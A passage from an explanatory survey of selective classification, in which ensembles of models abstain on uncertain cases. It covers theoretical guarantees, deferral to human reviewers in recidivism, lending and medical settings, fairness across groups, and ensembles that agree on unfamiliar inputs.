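For every 1,000 people in Old Adult, simple ensembling withholds about 90 wrong predictions and 140 correct ones. On COMPAS with random forests, it also withholds more correct predictions than wrong ones. At most 48% of the withheld predictions would have been wrong, assuming that forests that vote together are at least as accurate as single forests.

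An ensemble can also reach a low selective error by giving nearly every case it answers the same label. On South German Credit, a small set of loan records, a single decision tree was wrong on 32–33% of cases and predicted label 1 for about 71% of all cases. Simple ensembling abstained on 65% of cases and was wrong on about 10% of the rest, but it predicted label 1 for at least 98% of the cases it answered. A rule that always predicts label 1 would have made nearly the same predictions on those cases. The lower error rate would be of very little help to anyone trying to find applicants with label 0.

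### What a finite training set can guarantee

In 1970, Chow worked out the best possible curve for someone who knows the exact probability of each label in every case. The best policy is to abstain first on the cases where the more likely label is most often wrong. As the abstention rate rises, the error rate e of the next cases to be dropped falls steadily but never goes below the selective error v, so v never rises.

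In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume that one rule in a known class labels every case correctly. Their learner keeps every rule in that class that fits all the training examples, predicts when the kept rules agree and abstains when any two disagree. Its predictions are never wrong, because the correct rule is always among those kept. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method with this guarantee can abstain less.

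With N candidate rules and m training examples, this method's abstention rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

(N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

For N = 100 rules, m = 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the limit on the abstention rate is 7.2%. A learner that never abstains and uses any rule that fits the examples has an error rate of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m, or 0.76%. Avoiding each of the last mistakes may therefore take nearly ten abstentions.

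A learner can also choose a point between these extremes by predicting on a random part of the disputed cases. If the rules disagree on a share D of all cases, the selective error is

v = t·(1 − a/D)/(1 − a)

for abstention rates up to D. With t = 0.76% and D = 7.2%, abstaining on half of the disputed cases reduces the error rate to 0.39%. If D were equal to t, every disputed prediction would be a mistake and the formula would give the curve for a perfect ranking.

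The guarantee can become useless when the number of candidate rules is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct data on which a learner that uses linear classifiers must abstain on everything to be certain of making no mistakes. On easier data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the abstention rate needed shrinks in proportion to 1/m, apart from a logarithmic factor that grows quickly with the number of features.

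A bagged ensemble with κ = 1 also requires unanimity, but it has no such guarantee. Its 101 members are only a sample of the rules that could fit the data, each was trained without some of the examples, and the recorded labels may be noisy.

### Matching the best rule when labels are noisy

The next year, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* extended the method to noisy labels. There may then be no rule that fits every example, so the learner keeps all rules whose training error is within a certain margin of the lowest. It again predicts only when all of them agree. With high probability, the best rule in the class is among those kept, so the learner matches that rule's prediction on every case it answers. The best rule may be wrong on many of these cases, so the selective error can remain high.

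The margin has to be wide enough to allow for chance variation in the training error. El-Yaniv and Wiener set it at

4·√(2·(d·ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m),

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of rules is. For straight lines that separate points described by two features, d is 3. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 94 percentage points, so the learner keeps almost every line and abstains on nearly everything. It takes a million examples to bring the margin down to about 4 points.

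For practical use, El-Yaniv and Wiener turned the idea into a score. They retrained the classifier while forcing it to give a case the opposite label, and measured how much its training error rose. If the rise is small, the data barely support the original label, and the classifier should abstain. They computed this score on 11 bootstrap samples and took the median, because it varied a lot between samples.

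They compared the new score with the usual rule for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, which is to abstain on cases near the decision boundary. On five of six medical data sets, the new score gave a significantly better curve of error against abstention rate, and on the sixth the two were indistinguishable. On the Pima diabetes data, abstaining near the boundary never brought the error rate below 8%, however many cases were rejected, while the new score brought it steadily down to zero. Both methods used linear classifiers trained on the same 100 examples, so most of the difference came from the order in which they rejected cases.

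### Weighted votes over all rules

*Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers* proposes a method closer to bagging, in which many rules vote and the system abstains when the vote is close. Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004) give every rule in the class a vote with weight exp(−η·ε̂), where ε̂ is its training error and η controls how strongly the better rules dominate. With η = 100, a rule with a training error of 10% gets about 148 times the weight of one with 15%. The system takes the logarithm of the ratio of the total weights for the two labels, divides it by η, and abstains if the result is too close to zero.

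Freund and colleagues illustrate their goal with an example. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases, but the rule with the lowest training error is wrong on 5% because it fits the training data too closely. A system that never abstains does not identify where its extra mistakes are, but one that is allowed to abstain could do so on about 4% of cases and be wrong on about 1%.

They prove a weaker guarantee. If the best rule has an error rate of ε, the system errs on at most about 2ε of all cases and abstains on at most about 5ε, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The number of candidate rules affects the limit on abstentions but not the limit on mistakes, so if the class of rules is too rich for the data, the system abstains more instead of making more mistakes. If the class contains every possible way of labelling the cases, the system abstains on everything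 it did not see in training.

These limits are useful only when a very good rule exists. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases, the limits are about 2% and 5%. If it is wrong on 30%, as it might be on COMPAS, they are 60% and 150%, which are too high to be informative.

Freund and colleagues show that the factor of two in the limit on mistakes is unavoidable. Suppose all rules are right except on a share 2ε of cases, where slightly more than half of them are wrong, with different rules failing on different cases. Each rule is then wrong on about ε of all cases, but the vote is wrong on nearly 2ε, and its lead can be just large enough to avoid abstention. Voting can also do much better than the best rule. Suppose one rule is wrong on an eighth of cases and each of the many others is wrong on a quarter. If, on each case, three quarters of the others are right, the vote is always right.

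### The best curve for a given ensemble

The guarantees so far concern whole classes of rules, but an operator usually already has an ensemble. For a given ensemble, Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, calculates the best guaranteed curve of error against abstention rate. The calculation uses the members' votes on a large set of unlabelled cases and a minimum accuracy for each member, estimated from labelled data.

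Balsubramani treats the problem as a game between the system and an adversary. The system chooses its predictions and its probability of abstaining on each case, subject to a limit on the overall abstention rate. The adversary then chooses the true labels to cause as many mistakes as possible, but the labels must be consistent with the members' known accuracies. In the solution, the system gives each member a weight and adds up the weighted votes, counting one label as +1 and the other as −1. If the absolute value of the total is at least 1, the system always predicts. Otherwise, it predicts with a probability equal to that absolute value and abstains the rest of the time.

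Suppose an ensemble has two members that are each right on 80% of cases and disagree on 20%. Exactly one of them is wrong on each disputed case. Their error rates add up to 40 percentage points, and the disputed cases account for 20 of these. The other 20 come from shared mistakes, which are counted once for each member, so both members are wrong on 10% of all cases.

Without abstention, the system has to guess on the disputed cases and gets half of them wrong, so its total error rate is 20%. If it abstains on all the disputed cases, it is wrong on 10% of all cases, or 12.5% of those it predicts (its selective error). The members agree on all the remaining cases, so beyond an abstention rate of 20% the system can only abstain at random, and its selective error stays at 12.5%.

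Balsubramani proves that the best guaranteed curve is always convex, so the first abstentions avoid the most mistakes and later ones avoid fewer. The curve shows mistakes as a share of all cases, (1 − a)·v. Even random abstention brings this share down to zero, because a system that answers nothing makes no mistakes. Convexity implies the stronger result that e never falls below v, so the guaranteed selective error never rises as the system abstains more.

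This guarantee applies to error on the worst labels that the members' accuracies allow. On the actual labels, selective error can still rise, as it did for ensemble A. In small experiments, Balsubramani used yes-or-no features of the data as the ensemble members. On three data sets, the method did about as well as support vector machines that abstain near their decision boundary.

### Why real curves fall short of a perfect ranking

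The error rate on all Old Adult cases is about 15%, so a perfect ranking would eliminate every mistake at an abstention rate of 15%. The ensemble of random forests abstained on 23% of cases and was wrong on 8% of the rest. Random abstention would leave the error rate at about 15%, so at 23% abstention the ensemble achieved about half the error reduction of a perfect ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot measure this gap at each coverage level. Its area over all levels equals the excess area under the curve. They prove that the gap is at most the sum of several terms.

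- The first term is the noise among the predicted cases.
- Approximation error is how much less accurate the model is on these cases than the best possible classifier. (Their formula for this term is zero for a model that always predicts label 1, however often it is wrong, so the description in words is the safer guide.)
- Ranking error is the accuracy that the system loses by keeping the wrong cases. If it could have kept cases on which it is right 90% of the time but kept cases on which it is right 70% of the time, the ranking error is 20 points.
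- Statistical error comes from measuring the curve on a limited number of test cases.
- A last term covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the cases the system meets in use.

Among the salaried tenants, 60% repay their loans. With a perfect ranking, the ensemble would abstain on exactly the 40% who default, but no attainable ranking can separate them from those who repay, so the whole gap is due to noise. The clinic's patients with both mutations are an example of approximation error.

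The terms limit the gap but do not add up to it. At an abstention rate of zero, for example, every ranking keeps all the cases, so there is no gap even though noise and approximation error can both be large. Researchers also rarely know how much of the error on real data is noise. The analysis therefore cannot determine how much of the remaining 8% on Old Adult a better ranking could have removed.

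Sampling error matters most at high abstention rates. If the system abstains on 95% of 1,000 test cases, only 50 remain. An error rate of 10% measured on 50 cases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so an apparent rise or fall at that end of the curve may be due to chance.

Rabanser and Papernot tested their account by changing one factor at a time. On two sets of photographs, larger neural networks came closer to the perfect curve than a small one did. The gap to that curve was wider for images whose labels human annotators often disagreed on, and it widened when the researchers corrupted the test images.

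### Changing the order of the cases

Recalibrating a model's probabilities after training, which many developers do to improve abstention, often has little effect on the curve, because at a given abstention rate only the order of the cases matters. If a correction turns every 0.9 into 0.8 and every 0.8 into 0.7, the system still rejects the same cases first.

Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, it made the probabilities considerably more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. This supports combining models, though these ensembles averaged probabilities instead of counting votes. In the larger benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues found only a small advantage for such averages over a single network.

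Rabanser and Papernot also warn against rounding scores into a few bins, because the system has to choose at random among cases in the same bin. Vote splits have a similar weakness. If 70% of cases receive a unanimous vote, the votes cannot rank those cases. An operator who wants to abstain on more than 30% of cases would have to pick some of the unanimous ones at random, and the curve would be flat from there on. Averaging the members' probabilities can break these ties.

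An operator can check whether a better order exists by training a second model to predict whether the first is right on each case. If the second model identifies mistakes better than the original score does, some ranking error can still be removed. Rabanser and Papernot found smaller ranking errors in networks whose confidence predicted their mistakes well.

A bagged ensemble's out-of-bag votes can provide the training data for such a test. The second model may also find mistakes that don't show up in the votes. The clinic's ensemble is unanimous about patients with both mutations, but its out-of-bag predictions for them are repeatedly wrong. A model that can represent the interaction between the mutations could learn this from the recorded outcomes and rank these patients first for abstention.

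## What happens to the deferred cases, and whose cases they are

The trade-off curve leaves out the deferred cases, but someone still has to decide them, and some of those decisions will be wrong. If the downstream process is wrong on a share h of the deferred cases, the error rate of the whole system is

E = (1 − a)·v + a·h,

where a is the abstention rate and v the selective error. Without abstention, the ensemble would have had an error rate of t = (1 − a)·v + a·u, where u is the abstained-set error. The difference is

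E − t = a·(h − u).

Deferral therefore lowers the error rate of the whole system only if the downstream process makes fewer errors on the deferred cases than the majority vote would have. The selective error cancels out when the two error rates are compared, so a low v does not show that deferring helped.

The hypothetical ensemble from the first section abstained on 200 of 1,000 cases. It was wrong on 5% of the other 800 and would have been wrong on 35% of the 200, so its error rate without abstention would have been 11%. If human reviewers are wrong on 20% of the deferred cases, the system's error rate is 8%. If they are wrong on 45%, it is 13%, although the selective error is still 5%.

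A reviewer's overall error rate is a poor guide to h. Suppose a reviewer would be wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases. If 80 of those mistakes fall on the 200 deferred cases, h is 40% and the system's error rate is 12%, which is worse than the ensemble alone (11%) or the reviewer alone (10%). This can happen whenever people and models find the same cases hard.

On COMPAS, simple ensembling with random forests abstained on 54% of defendants and was wrong on about 23.5% of the rest. If judges were wrong on 40% of the deferred defendants, the whole system's error rate would be about 32%, compared with 36–37% for a single forest. To bring that rate down to 23.5%, judges would have to be as accurate on the defendants the forests disagreed about as the forests were on the others.

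### What a second decision can add

Whether a second decision is better than the first depends on why the first was likely to be wrong. An expert who reads the same file the models used may do well on the self-employed diver, because general knowledge of the trade can make up for the lack of similar borrowers. But 60% of the salaried tenants repay, and the file doesn't show which ones, so the expert, like anyone who sees only the file, will be wrong about at least 40% of them.

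A stronger model has the same limit. It can correct bias, for example by representing the interaction between the clinic's two mutations, but only in the cases that reach it. The first ensemble is unanimous about patients with both mutations, so it would never defer them. If the stronger model is more accurate on every kind of case, the operator would make fewer errors by using it for everything, so the only benefit of deferral is that it saves computation.

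Gathering more information can reduce noise, because noise is defined relative to the available features. Suppose bank statements divide the tenants into two equally large groups, one in which 90% repay and one in which 30% do. Predicting repayment for the first group and default for the second is wrong 20% of the time instead of 40%. Collecting the statements takes effort and delays the bank's decision.

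The simplest downstream process is a fixed default, such as releasing every deferred prisoner or granting every deferred loan. Its error rate is the share of deferred cases the default gets wrong. Cooper and colleagues did not test a default, but its effect can be calculated from their COMPAS results. Of the defendants on whom the random forests abstained, about 49% of the non-white and 45% of the white defendants reoffended. The following figures assume that the system predicts that no deferred defendant will reoffend.

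| Per 1,000 defendants | Single forest: false positives | Single forest: false negatives | With the default: false positives | With the default: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 180 | 190 | 46 | 326 |
| White | 160 | 199 | 32 | 322 |

The total number of mistakes hardly changes, but most of them are now false negatives. For every 1,000 people, the default prevents about 130 wrong high-risk labels but misses about as many additional reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

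### The lowest-risk policy in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo argue for a default of this kind in assessing prisoners before release. Their lowest-risk policy gives each person the lowest score that any of their 78 models assigns. With two labels, the system predicts reoffending only if all 78 models do. The models disagree on about 30% of the test cases, and everyone in that group gets the favourable label without review.

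The policy was tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison for a new offence within five years. The single models are the scoring systems that the search started from, and their figures are averages over ten runs.

| | Single model | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 31.1% |
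| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |

For every 1,000 people released, the policy avoids about 108 false alarms and misses about 41 more reoffenders. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will reoffend would have been right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders, hardly changed. The policy mostly replaced false alarms with missed reoffenders, and raising a single model's cut-off might have had much the same effect.

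The composition of the training data probably contributed too. For people released between 2015 and 2018, Singh and Castillo could include those who had already reoffended but not those who hadn't, because the five years were not yet over. About 55% of the training cases were therefore reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data will tend to predict reoffending too often, and any rule that favours predicting no reoffending will partly correct this. Singh and Castillo mention the missing non-reoffenders as one reason for the policy's success, but point out that any training set for a working system would lack them too.

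Their main argument for the policy is the legal principle of *favor rei*, that doubt should benefit the accused. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour before release, so it treats the assessment as uncertain. Prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule and don't know that an equally good model would have rated them lower, so they have little chance of contesting the result. The policy automatically gives them what a successful appeal would have obtained. Each score also still comes from a single interpretable scoring system, which is easier to explain than a vote of 78 models.

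One weakness is that the policy becomes more lenient as the pool of models grows. Adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it, so in a large enough pool a single odd model can determine the outcome of many cases. The argument also applies only to punitive decisions, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge. A lender can grant every disputed loan, but some of those borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay. In a medical diagnosis, it may not be clear which label is in the patient's favour.

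### How well people decide deferred cases

Most evidence about human judgment covers all cases, not just the deferred ones. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, showed online volunteers short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data. The volunteers were right about 62% of the time on average, and the majority vote of a group of 20 was right 67% of the time. The COMPAS tool was right 65% of the time. If people are wrong on a third or more of all defendants, their error rate is probably higher on the defendants an ensemble disagrees on. Judges know more about a defendant than the volunteers did, but these figures give no reason to assume h is small.

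People's mistakes may also lean in one direction. Singh and Castillo cite a 2025 user study by Portela and colleagues as finding that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. Deferring a prisoner's case to such a reviewer therefore makes an unfavourable decision more likely. The same study supports a structured procedure in which trained professionals see the model's assessment and may overrule it.

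A reviewer's decision is not always final. In Catalonia, prison staff can lower a score from RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool, if they give reasons. But according to press reports that Singh and Castillo cite, prosecutors have quoted the original high score in parole proceedings to oppose release. Staff time is also limited. Prisons are supposed to assess every prisoner every six months but often take longer, and a system that deferred half its cases would add to this workload.

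Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they know about the deferral. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to judge wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. Participants did significantly better when they knew the model had deferred the photograph but did not see its prediction. A close vote is weak evidence for the leading label, so a reviewer who sees that label may give it too much weight. An operator could tell reviewers that the vote was close without revealing which label was ahead.

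### Learning to defer

An ensemble that abstains below an agreement threshold defers the same people's cases whether the reviewer is a specialist or a trainee. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), includes the reviewer's decisions in the training data so that the system can learn which cases that reviewer handles well.

For a given case, let p be the probability that the model's label is right and m the probability that the reviewer's is. If reviews cost nothing, the rule that minimises the whole system's error is to defer whenever m is greater than p. A threshold on agreement uses the vote as a rough indicator of p and leaves out m.

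For example, suppose a bank's ensemble disagrees on two groups of 100 applicants, and a loan officer has time to review only 100 of the 200. The votes are closest for the first group, who are self-employed. The ensemble is wrong on 40% of these applicants and the loan officer on 45%. The second group recently moved to the country. The ensemble is wrong on 30% of them, but the officer can phone their employers and is wrong on only 5%.

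| Who goes to the loan officer | Mistakes on self-employed applicants | Mistakes on recent arrivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| The closest votes | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Those the officer judges better than the ensemble | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Deferring the cases with the closest votes gives a worse result than deferring none. A system that had learned the officer's strengths would defer the recent arrivals instead. It could also defer cases on which the ensemble is unanimous, such as the clinic's patients with both mutations, if the records showed that doctors usually get these right.

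Some methods train the predictor and the deferral rule together, so the predictor can be less accurate on cases the reviewer will decide and fit the rest more closely. This helps most when the model is too simple to fit all the cases well.

The method needs more data than a threshold does. Someone has to record the reviewer's decisions on many cases of every kind, including cases the system would not normally defer, along with the correct decision for each. The correct decision is often impossible to learn. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The rule also becomes outdated when the reviewer leaves or starts to work differently. An agreement threshold is easier to set up because it needs no information about the reviewer, but the operator still has to measure h to know whether deferral helps.

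### Auditing ensembles of language models

Banerjee and colleagues study how the size of an ensemble affects the cases it sends to human experts. Their score starts with the ensemble's margin, the distance of its average probability from one half, and subtracts a penalty for local instability. To measure instability, they add small random changes to the numerical representation of the input and record how far each member's probability moves. With M members f₁ to f_M and S altered inputs v₁ to v_S, the score for a case x is

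c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − (1/MS) Σ |f_k(x) − f_k(v_j)|,

where f̄(x) is the average probability and the sum runs over all members and altered inputs. The system diverts the case to an expert if the score is below a threshold β.

If the average probability is 0.90, which is 0.40 above 0.5, and the members' outputs move by 0.04 on average, the score is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. If every member gives 0.53 and the outputs move by 0.01 on average, the score is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. With β = 0.25, the system predicts the first case and diverts the second, even though all the members vote for the same class in the second case.

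They distinguish two ways such a system can go wrong. An audit risk is a wrong prediction that the system does not divert, and an audit cost is a diverted case that the ensemble would have labelled correctly. They assume that the experts are always right (h = 0), so the whole-system error is (1 − a)·v, the share of all cases that are audit risks.

The experiments used three language models that are small by the standards of 2026. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether two sentences had the same meaning. T0 was trained to predict income in the Adult census data and whether bank customers would open a term deposit, with each table row rewritten as text. For each combination of model and task, the experiments kept 100 trained models with nearly the same accuracy. These models differed in their random seeds and not in their training samples, so they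 are not bagged ensembles. The experiments then drew 500 smaller ensembles of each size and compared them with the full set of 100.

The figures below are calculated from Banerjee and colleagues' outcome tables. Both columns give shares of all test cases, for ensembles of 1, 10 and 100 models.

| Task and model | Wrong predictions not diverted (1 / 10 / 100) | Cases diverted (1 / 10 / 100) |
|---|---|---|
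| Same meaning, BERT | 6.8% / 2.9% / 1.7% | 21% / 31% / 38% |
| Same meaning, RoBERTa | 6.1% / 3.2% / 2.7% | 16% / 22% / 26% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 3.2% / 2.1% / 1.3% | 15% / 19% / 24% |
| Bank customers, T0 | 10.2% / 8.2% / 5.4% | 24% / 26% / 36% |
| Income, T0 | 8.6% / 6.6% / 5.0% | 25% / 28% / 35% |

Larger ensembles let fewer mistakes through, but they also divert more cases. One passage in the paper describes diversions as falling with ensemble size, which contradicts its tables. Diversions probably rise because an average is less extreme than a single estimate. If one model gives a probability of 0.95 and another 0.45, the first alone has a margin of 0.45, but their average of 0.70 has a margin of 0.20. With a fixed β, averaging therefore pushes more cases below the threshold.

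Some of the benefit of a larger ensemble might therefore come from abstaining more. On the sentence-pair task, an ensemble of 100 BERT models would have been wrong on 14% of all cases, hardly fewer than the 15% for a single model. A fairer test would give the single model a stricter threshold, so that it also abstained on 38% of cases, and then count its mistakes on the rest.

The assumption that experts never err also makes large ensembles look better. Suppose the experts are wrong on 20% of the diverted sentence pairs. The whole-system error is then 6.8 + 0.2 × 21 = 11.0% with one BERT model, 9.1% with ten and 9.3% with 100. If the experts are wrong on 30%, the error is about 13% with either one model or 100. The ensemble of 100 has a lower error than the ensemble of ten only if the experts are wrong on less than about 16% of the diverted pairs.

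The penalty for instability seems to matter less than the averaging. Banerjee and colleagues compared the ranking by their score with a ranking by disagreement among all 100 models. For ten BERT models on the sentence pairs, the rank correlation was 0.893 with the penalty and 0.884 without it. On the income data, the margin alone did slightly better. An operator who doesn't want to run every model on many altered copies of each input would lose little by using the margin alone.

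They also prove that if the average of all possible models has a high score on some case, a small ensemble will probably give it a high score too. The chance of falling short by more than a tolerance ε shrinks exponentially with the numbers of members and altered inputs. One term of the bound on this chance is 2·exp(−Mε²/8d²), where M is the number of members and d is the furthest that any model's probability can be from the average. With ten members, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.02, this term is practically zero. With d = 0.4 it is 1.85, which makes the bound useless because no probability exceeds 1. The guarantee therefore weakens as the models' probabilities spread further from the average.

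### Uneven abstention

A single threshold can defer one group of people much more often than another. On the Old Adult census data, Cooper and colleagues found the following abstention rates for men and women at κ = 0.75.

| Type of model | Simple ensembling: men | Simple ensembling: women | Super ensembling: men | Super ensembling: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 28.4% | 11.2% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
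| Decision trees | 37.7% | 18.2% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Logistic regression | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper describes super ensembling as abstaining more equally. This is true in percentage points, since with random forests the gap between men and women falls from 17.2 to 3.4. But the ratio rises slightly, because the same system defers men 2.5 times as often as women with simple ensembling and 2.7 times as often with super ensembling.

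The overall rates also don't show who is deferred within each group. The paper reports enough about predictions and errors to work out how simple ensembling with random forests handled high and low earners.

| Group | Abstained | Predicted correctly | Predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women earning over $50,000 | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| Women earning less | 7% | 92% | 1% |
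| Men earning less | 23% | 74% | 3% |

High-earning men and women were equally likely to be deferred. Men were deferred more often overall because more of them earn over $50,000 and because the trees in the forests often disagreed about men who earn less. If a bank used these predictions to offer loans, high-earning women would still have the most reason to complain, because the bank would make an immediate offer to 32% of high-earning women and 42% of high-earning men.

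Cooper and colleagues write that uneven abstention is "arguably better" than predicting more inaccurately and arbitrarily for one group. The Old Adult data fit this argument in one respect, since the ensemble abstained more often on men, the group with more errors. A single random forest was wrong about 21% of men and 9% of women. Cooper and colleagues add that such differences in abstention were rare in their experiments. On COMPAS, random forests abstained on 54% of both white and non-white defendants. In a set of 244,107 mortgage records from New York in 2017, abstention rates were about equal for Hispanic or Latino applicants and other applicants.

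The argument depends on deferral being better for a person than an unreliable prediction. It may not be, if review takes months or the reviewer is less accurate for that group. Each group's whole-system error depends on its own a, v and h. On the predicted cases in Old Adult, simple ensembling with random forests was wrong on 10.7% of men and 4.2% of women, a gap of 6.5 points. If reviewers were wrong on 40% of the deferred cases in both groups, the whole system would be wrong on 19% of men and 8% of women, a gap of nearly 11 points. A fairness measure that covers only the predicted cases leaves out the reviewers' mistakes and the burden of waiting for a review.

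### How fair the predictions are

Cooper and colleagues claim that most of the usual fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for arbitrariness. On COMPAS, for example, they report that false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differ by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points. Individual models often have very different error rates for different groups, but these differences vary with the training sample and mostly cancel out when the models are combined. A researcher who trains only a few models could therefore report an unfairness that another sample would not reproduce.

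The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as the share of people with label 0 whom the model labels 1. In its tables, however, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the error rate for every group, so both are shares of all the group's predicted cases, including people with the other label. Readers can use the reported shares of positive predictions to recover the usual rates.

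| Data and rate | Groups | Single model: reported | Single model: usual definition | Simple ensembling: reported | Simple ensembling: usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression, false positives | Non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% | 29% / 21% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 22% / 13% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, false negatives | Non-white / white | 18.3% / 20.7% | 37% / 53% | 16.5% / 20.5% | 34% / 55% |
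| Old Adult, random forests, false negatives | Women / men | 5.3% / 11.6% | 46% / 37% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 46% / 29% |

By the usual definition, COMPAS is not close to fair. Among defendants who did not reoffend, non-white defendants were considerably more likely than white defendants to get a high-risk label, and abstention left this gap about as wide. On Old Adult, the usual definition reverses the direction of the reported gap between men and women. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the forests missed women more often than men, and abstention widened the difference from about 10 to 17 points. The reported figures instead suggest that false negatives mainly affect men and that abstention narrows the difference from 6.3 to 4.1 points.

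This correction doesn't affect the finding that single models are unreliable evidence of unfairness, because that finding is about how much results vary from sample to sample. Overall error rates on COMPAS really are almost equal, at about 33% for both groups with a single logistic regression. But combining models can only average out differences that come from the training sample. When one group reoffends more often in the recorded data, even very stable models can make different kinds of mistakes about the two groups.

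In the mortgage data, the gap in false negative rates between Hispanic or Latino applicants and others widened, although the two groups' abstention rates did not differ much. The reported rates for single random forests were 10.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% for others. Simple ensembling reduced them to 3.3% and 2.2%, and super ensembling to 8.0% and 5.8%. The gap grew from 0.7 percentage points to 1.1 with simple ensembling and 2.2 with super ensembling. Cooper and colleagues point out that the 0.7-point gap is an average over thousands of forests, so a lender who deployed only one might have seen a larger gap.

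Jones, Sagawa and colleagues had already found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), they let neural networks abstain when confidence was low, on five image and text datasets. Abstention raised average accuracy, but it often helped least in the groups where accuracy was lowest, and in some of those groups accuracy fell as the networks abstained more.

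This can happen because the rule for the slope of the trade-off curve also applies within each group. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and a model has learned a shortcut that works for group A but produces errors for group B.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure, would be right | Unsure, would be wrong | Error without abstention | Error with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
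| Group A | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0% |
| Group B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 57% |

Abstaining on the unsure cases removes every mistake in group A. In group B it removes mostly correct predictions and leaves the confident mistakes. The average error rate falls from 30% to about 27%, which hides the harm to group B. Abstaining when a bagged ensemble disagrees can cause the same harm if its members all learn the same shortcut. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group when they first trained the networks to be about equally accurate across groups.

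Later methods control abstention in each group directly. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with Abstention but without Disparities*, adjust a trained model's scores so that the operator can set the abstention rate for every group and also limit differences in how often the groups receive a favourable prediction. But equalising abstention rates in Old Adult by deferring fewer men would mean releasing predictions for another 17% of men, all of them cases on which the forests disagree. Deferring more women instead would send reviewers many cases that the forests usually get right.

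## Unfamiliar inputs, poisoned data and misuse of abstention

The test cases in the COMPAS and census experiments came from the same records as the training data. In use, an ensemble also receives cases unlike any in its training data, and some people have reasons to influence its votes. Under these conditions, agreement among the members is much weaker evidence that a prediction is safe to release.

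### Agreement far from the training data

A bank might use 101 logistic regressions to predict repayment from annual income alone. Their boundaries between default and repayment range from 28,000 to 32,000 euros, depending on their bootstrap samples, so they disagree about an applicant who earns 30,000. If a clerk enters another applicant's income of 20,000 euros in cents, as 2,000,000, the value is far above every boundary, and all 101 models predict repayment with a probability close to 1. With the correct income, all 101 would predict default.

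Deep trees have the same problem. If a tree's highest income threshold is 90,000 euros, everyone above it reaches the same leaf, so the applicant with the mistyped income gets the label of the highest earners in the training data. Other bootstrap samples may move the threshold to 85,000 or 95,000, but an income of two million is still above it.

With two features, linear boundaries that differ slightly in slope spread apart with distance, so the members disagree about some distant inputs. But if the boundaries' angles all lie within a range of 10 degrees, then far from the data the members disagree only in two wedges that cover 20 of the 360 degrees, and they agree in about 94% of directions.

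Resampling split the votes on the self-employed diver because the bank had a few similar borrowers, who appeared more often in some members' training samples than in others. An applicant who resembles no past borrower may get a unanimous vote, since none of the samples contains anyone similar.

Unfamiliar cases can therefore raise the error rate without raising the abstention rate. The hypothetical ensemble from the first section abstained on 200 of 1,000 cases and was wrong on 40 of the other 800. If it also votes unanimously on 50 unfamiliar cases and gets half of them wrong, its selective error rises from 5% to 7.6%. The abstention rate falls from 20% to 19%, so an operator who monitors only abstentions would see nothing alarming.

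Rabanser and Papernot suggest importance weighting as one remedy for changed data. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new cases. If 10% of past borrowers but 40% of new applicants are self-employed, each self-employed borrower gets a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of about 0.67. Weighting cannot help with a kind of applicant that is missing from the training data, because there are no examples to weight.

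### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

No classifier that must answer every case can guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary new data, because the training labels don't determine the labels of unfamiliar inputs. One that may abstain can do better. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a framework for this, known as PQ learning, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled new cases, and it returns a classifier together with a rule for rejecting cases. In the simplest version, the same unknown rule determines the correct labels of old and new cases. The learner must meet two limits:

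- The share of new cases that it accepts and labels wrongly is at most ε, apart from an allowance for noisy labels.
- It rejects at most a share η of cases from the same source as the training data.

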